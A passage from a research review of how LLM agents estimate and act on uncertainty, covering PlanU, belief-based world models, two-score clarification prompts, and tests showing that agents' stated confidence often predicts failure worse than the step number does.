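| PlanU | 100% | 84.2% | 52.4% | 23.8% |

The advantage was smaller with a version of Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and PlanU tied with RAP on the longest tasks with that model. PlanU completed 38% of 45 travel-planning tasks with random flight and train delays, compared with 23% for the next best method. In an online shop where slow connections made some actions fail, PlanU succeeded on half the tasks and the next best method on 30%, but there were only ten tasks.

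According to its paper, PlanU handles both "environmental uncertainty", which is chance, and "LLM uncertainty", which is variability in what the language model writes. This variability isn't the same as a lack of knowledge. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, and a model that has complete information about a scene can describe it as either "the table is left of the person" or "the person is right of the table". PlanU treats descriptions with similar meanings as the same situation, which removes differences in wording but not gaps in knowledge.

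The unfamiliarity term is the part of PlanU closest to a measure of ignorance. Deng and colleagues describe it as an estimate of environmental uncertainty, although the method behind it, random network distillation, was designed not to respond to randomness.

PlanU also makes little use of the spread it stores. By default, its score uses only the average of the quantiles, so a gamble and a sure reward with the same average get the same value. PETS likewise ranks actions by their average reward. When Deng and colleagues replaced the quantiles with a single average, PlanU failed on the harder of two cooking tasks and learned more slowly in a simulated house. Since the default score ignores the spread, the quantiles must have helped by improving the estimate of the average. These experiments give good evidence that a planner should allow for random results, but no evidence that it benefits from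 estimating how much of its uncertainty comes from ignorance.

PlanU's search also needs an environment where it can try actions repeatedly. Failed actions in its experiments did no damage, so the agent could try again. An agent can't rely on retrying when the action is deleting a database.

### Looking before acting

The agent in the Frozen Lake experiment avoided a hidden danger but had no way to look for it. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that can look, and distinguishes pragmatic actions, which mainly bring the agent closer to its goal, from epistemic actions, which mainly reduce its uncertainty about the current state of the world.

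Kumar and colleagues give the example of a car that is about to change lanes without having checked its blind spot. Most world models only simulate what will happen next. If there is a 10% chance of another car in the blind spot, five simulated futures will all show a free lane 59% of the time. Even if the simulations disagree, the cause could be ignorance about the blind spot or unpredictable driving. Kumar and colleagues therefore let the language model query the world model directly for the information it has about the present.

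The experiments tested this in three text-based environments. One of them, ALFWorld, is a simulated home in which an agent might have to find an egg, heat it and put it somewhere. The world model keeps a probability for each place the egg could be. With ten equally likely places, each starts at 10%. If the agent looks in three of them and doesn't find the egg, those three drop to zero and the other seven rise to about 14% each. If it finds the egg, that place gets 100%. When the agent asks where the egg is, the world model lists the remaining places in order of probability.

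The researchers tested agents with this list, with a separate tool that simulates actions, with both, and with neither. In ALFWorld and the grid-based BabyAI, the simulation tool only checks whether a proposed action is possible. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with two styles of prompting. Agents with both tools did better than the basic agent in every case, and generally better than agents with only one. Sonnet already solved most tasks in two of the environments and became only a little faster there. It improved much more in BabyAI, where the agent can see only part of the grid.

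To check whether the improvement came simply from better memory, the researchers tested a world model that remembered everything the agent had seen but described other objects only as not yet observed. The full version did consistently better, but it also had inside information about the game, so the comparison changes two things at once. In one case, Sonnet failed to find an egg because it searched places where the game never puts eggs. With the full world model, it received a list that left out those places, and it found the egg in the garbage can.

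A further experiment separates these effects better. The researchers changed ALFWorld so that some places were much more likely than others to hold the object, and gave one group of agents the list of possible places in random order without the probabilities. These agents eventually did about as well as agents with the probabilities, but took longer. The longer search is expected, because with ten possible places and the distribution the researchers used, an agent that searches the most likely places first needs about 2.9 looks on average, while an agent that searches in random order needs 5.5.

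So the agents benefited from knowing how likely each possibility was, not just which possibilities remained. But all the uncertainty that the world model tracked came from not knowing where things were, so an agent never had to work out whether looking would help or whether the outcome was random. Kumar and colleagues wrote the world models by hand for each environment, so the results show how much an accurate estimate helps, but not whether an agent could learn to make one.

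### Separate scores for the action and the request

An agent may have low confidence because its task is hard or because the user's request is vague, and only the second problem calls for a question to the user. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore asks the model for two scores at every step. The model first rates the request:

- 0 if it specifies everything that matters
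- 0.5 if it leaves open at least one choice on which the user probably has a preference
- 1 if critical details are missing

If the rating is 0.5 or higher, the prompt requires the agent to ask for clarification. The model also chooses an action and scores its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the action will help complete the task. Both scores and the reasons for them stay in the agent's history.

Matsnev compared this method with two others in which the agent rates only its confidence in the action. ReAct+UE discards the score after each step, while UAM keeps it in the history. Both prompts also included an instruction to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous.

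The tests used ALFWorld and an online shop called WebShop. Matsnev made half the tasks incomplete, for example by removing the color of a product or changing "put a mug on the desk" to "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about an incomplete task, it received the full version and carried on. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of the agent's questions that concerned incomplete tasks with the share of incomplete tasks that it asked about. A perfect score is 1.

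| Model | WebShop: ReAct+UE | WebShop: UAM | WebShop: two scores | ALFWorld: ReAct+UE | ALFWorld: UAM | ALFWorld: two scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.125 | 0.143 | 0.151 | 0.367 | 0.538 | 0.638 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp | 0.116 | 0.176 | 0.614 | 0.771 | 0.767 | 0.722 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.405 | 0.355 | 0.756 | 0.087 | 0.383 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.074 | 0.168 | 0.505 | 0.433 | 0.568 | 0.639 |
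| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.165 | 0.220 | 0.250 | 0.299 | 0.241 | 0.722 |
| Average | 0.177 | 0.212 | 0.455 | 0.391 | 0.499 | 0.678 |

Using two scores raised F1 for nine of the ten combinations of model and environment. But if half the tasks are incomplete, an agent that always asks gets an F1 of 0.667, which is close to the two-score average on ALFWorld and well above it on WebShop. Accuracy is more informative, because always asking is right only half the time. Agents using two scores correctly decided whether to ask in 68% of ALFWorld tasks on average, compared with 58% for ReAct+UE and 63% for UAM. On WebShop they were right 49% of the time, which is no better than chance, though the other methods did worse.

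Better decisions about when to ask didn't lead to more completed tasks. On the ALFWorld tasks, the average success rate was 37% with two scores and 41% with either of the other methods. Most of this gap came from DeepSeek, which asked too often with two scores and completed only 23% of tasks, compared with 54% with ReAct+UE. Across the study's five benchmarks, agents completed an average of 27.0% of tasks with two scores, 27.8% with UAM and 28.6% with ReAct+UE. Matsnev calls this "capability dilution" and suggests that reasoning about uncertainty takes the place of some of the agent's reasoning about the task. Differences this small could also be noise, because each combination had only one run of about 100 tasks.

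Besides a second score, the two-score prompt added a detailed explanation of what counts as ambiguous, an instruction to be meticulous, and a fixed rule for when to ask. To measure the effect of separating the scores, Matsnev would have to add the same explanation and a similar rule to a single-score prompt. The two scores also don't separate ignorance from chance, because the request score covers only ignorance about what the user wants, and low confidence in an action could reflect chance or any other missing knowledge.

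### How uncertainty changes along a run

In most of these tasks, the agent learns as it goes. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, argue that estimates of an agent's uncertainty should allow for this. They add up the uncertainty over a whole run:

total = uncertainty of the initial request + sum over turns of (uncertainty of the action + uncertainty of the reply)

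The reply can come from a user or a tool, and each term depends on everything that has happened so far. If the agent asks a useful question, the answer makes its later actions more certain. Oh and colleagues criticize existing methods for ignoring this. These methods often average the uncertainty of the agent's actions without distinguishing those that gathered information from those that made an irreversible change.

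The total has a similar weakness if entropy is the measure. Suppose a user wants the agent to drop one of two tables, and the agent considers both equally likely. If it picks one at random, its action contributes 1 bit. If it asks first, the question contributes 0 bits, the user's reply 1 bit and the final action 0 bits. The total is 1 bit either way, even though the agent is sure to drop the right table only if it asks. A useful measure has to distinguish uncertainty that the agent resolves by asking from uncertainty that it resolves by guessing.

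Oh and colleagues analyzed runs of GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and a phone company. They tried two measures based on the probabilities of the agent's words, as well as the confidence it stated. Given one successful and one failed run, the word-based measures ranked them correctly 47 to 66% of the time and stated confidence 52 to 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. (One of the four sets of runs had a success rate of 96.5%, so its figures rest on very few failures.)

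Falling uncertainty wasn't a reliable sign of progress either. In the phone-company tasks, the agents' average uncertainty dropped more sharply toward the end of failed runs than of successful ones. An agent's model was also a poor guide to how predictable the user was, because the probabilities it gave to the user's messages differed greatly from those of the model playing the user.

This analysis does not separate ignorance from chance. Oh and colleagues also point out that an agent may be uncertain about its next step simply because several steps would be equally good, the same problem that arises with questions that have several right answers.

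### Matching the response to the source

Lin and colleagues sort an agent's uncertainty into five sources and suggest responses to each:

| Source | Example | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aleatoric | A request with several valid readings | Ask the user |
| Epistemic | A missing or outdated fact | Look it up or defer to somebody else |
| Tools and environment | An unreliable program or conflicting search results | Verify, repeat the query or use another source |
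| Accumulated | An early mistake that affects later steps | Make a new plan, undo steps or intervene early |
| Other agents | Several agents that agree because they share an error | Weigh their claims, arbitrate or keep dissenting views |

These categories are more practical than a division between ignorance and chance, because each one is paired with a response. The response may not help, however. For example, repeating a query is useless if the tool returns a stored answer. The table also has no row for actions with random results that no check can predict. Lin and colleagues drew the pairings from the literature and didn't test whether an agent that follows them does better than one that applies a single threshold.

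### Stated confidence against the step number

Lin and colleagues tested whether an agent's stated confidence is useful as a warning. At every step, they asked the agent how likely it was to succeed in the end. They compared its answers with a simple statistical model that used only the step number, and no information about what the agent had done, to predict success from how often agents in other runs had succeeded after reaching that step.

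The experiments used 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require the agent to combine facts from several articles, and about 900 runs of ALFWorld with a limit of 50 steps. "Ranking" in the table is the probability that a moment in a successful run gets a higher score than a moment in a failed one. "Error" is the average squared gap between the predicted probability of success and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure).

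| Task and model | Ranking, stated | Ranking, step number | Error, stated | Error, step number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.591 | 0.562 | 0.251 | 0.228 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.533 | 0.755 | 0.300 | 0.168 |
| ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.293 | 0.768 | 0.595 | 0.089 |

On HotpotQA, the differences between the step number and Llama's stated confidence were too small to establish which was better. On ALFWorld, the step number was clearly better on both measures, and Llama's confidence was misleading because it tended to be higher in runs that failed. The step number works well there because successful agents finish early, while failing agents continue toward the step limit. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same HotpotQA questions, stated confidence ranked runs better than the step number did, but its probabilities were much less accurate.

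The baseline had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to past results but left the agents' stated confidence unadjusted. When they adjusted the stated confidence using past results too, it became well calibrated, but its ranking on ALFWorld was still much worse than the baseline's. For Llama, the adjusted prediction was almost the same at every step of every run.

Matsnev found a related problem in ALFWorld runs by GPT-5.1, where the length of a run predicted failure at least as well as the agent's confidence scores did. Run length alone ranked successful and failed runs correctly 96 to 99% of the time. Multiplying the confidence scores together, with a correction for the number of steps, did so 90 to 96% of the time, depending on the prompt. Replacing the scores with random numbers still gave 92 to 94%. A live monitor can't use a run's total length, which isn't known until the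 run ends.

These experiments tested single scores, so they can't show whether separating ignorance from chance helps. They do set a minimum standard for any new pair of scores, which should predict failure better than the step number does, not just better than the agent's stated confidence.

Lin and colleagues also found that the agents became more overconfident as runs went on. On HotpotQA, Qwen's stated probability of success was 17 points too low on average at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. On ALFWorld, Llama's was 30 points too high over the first ten steps and 83 points too high over the last ten. Gemini showed the same pattern, although only 13 of its predictions came from late steps.

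By then a warning would often have come too late. On ALFWorld, the first mistake typically came about a third of the way through a run for Qwen and a fifth of the way for Llama. Both models' average confidence in that action was above 84%. In about 60% of the runs with a mistake, the agent later got back to a position as good as its earlier one, but only 8 to 10% of them succeeded, because the agent had used up too many of its steps.
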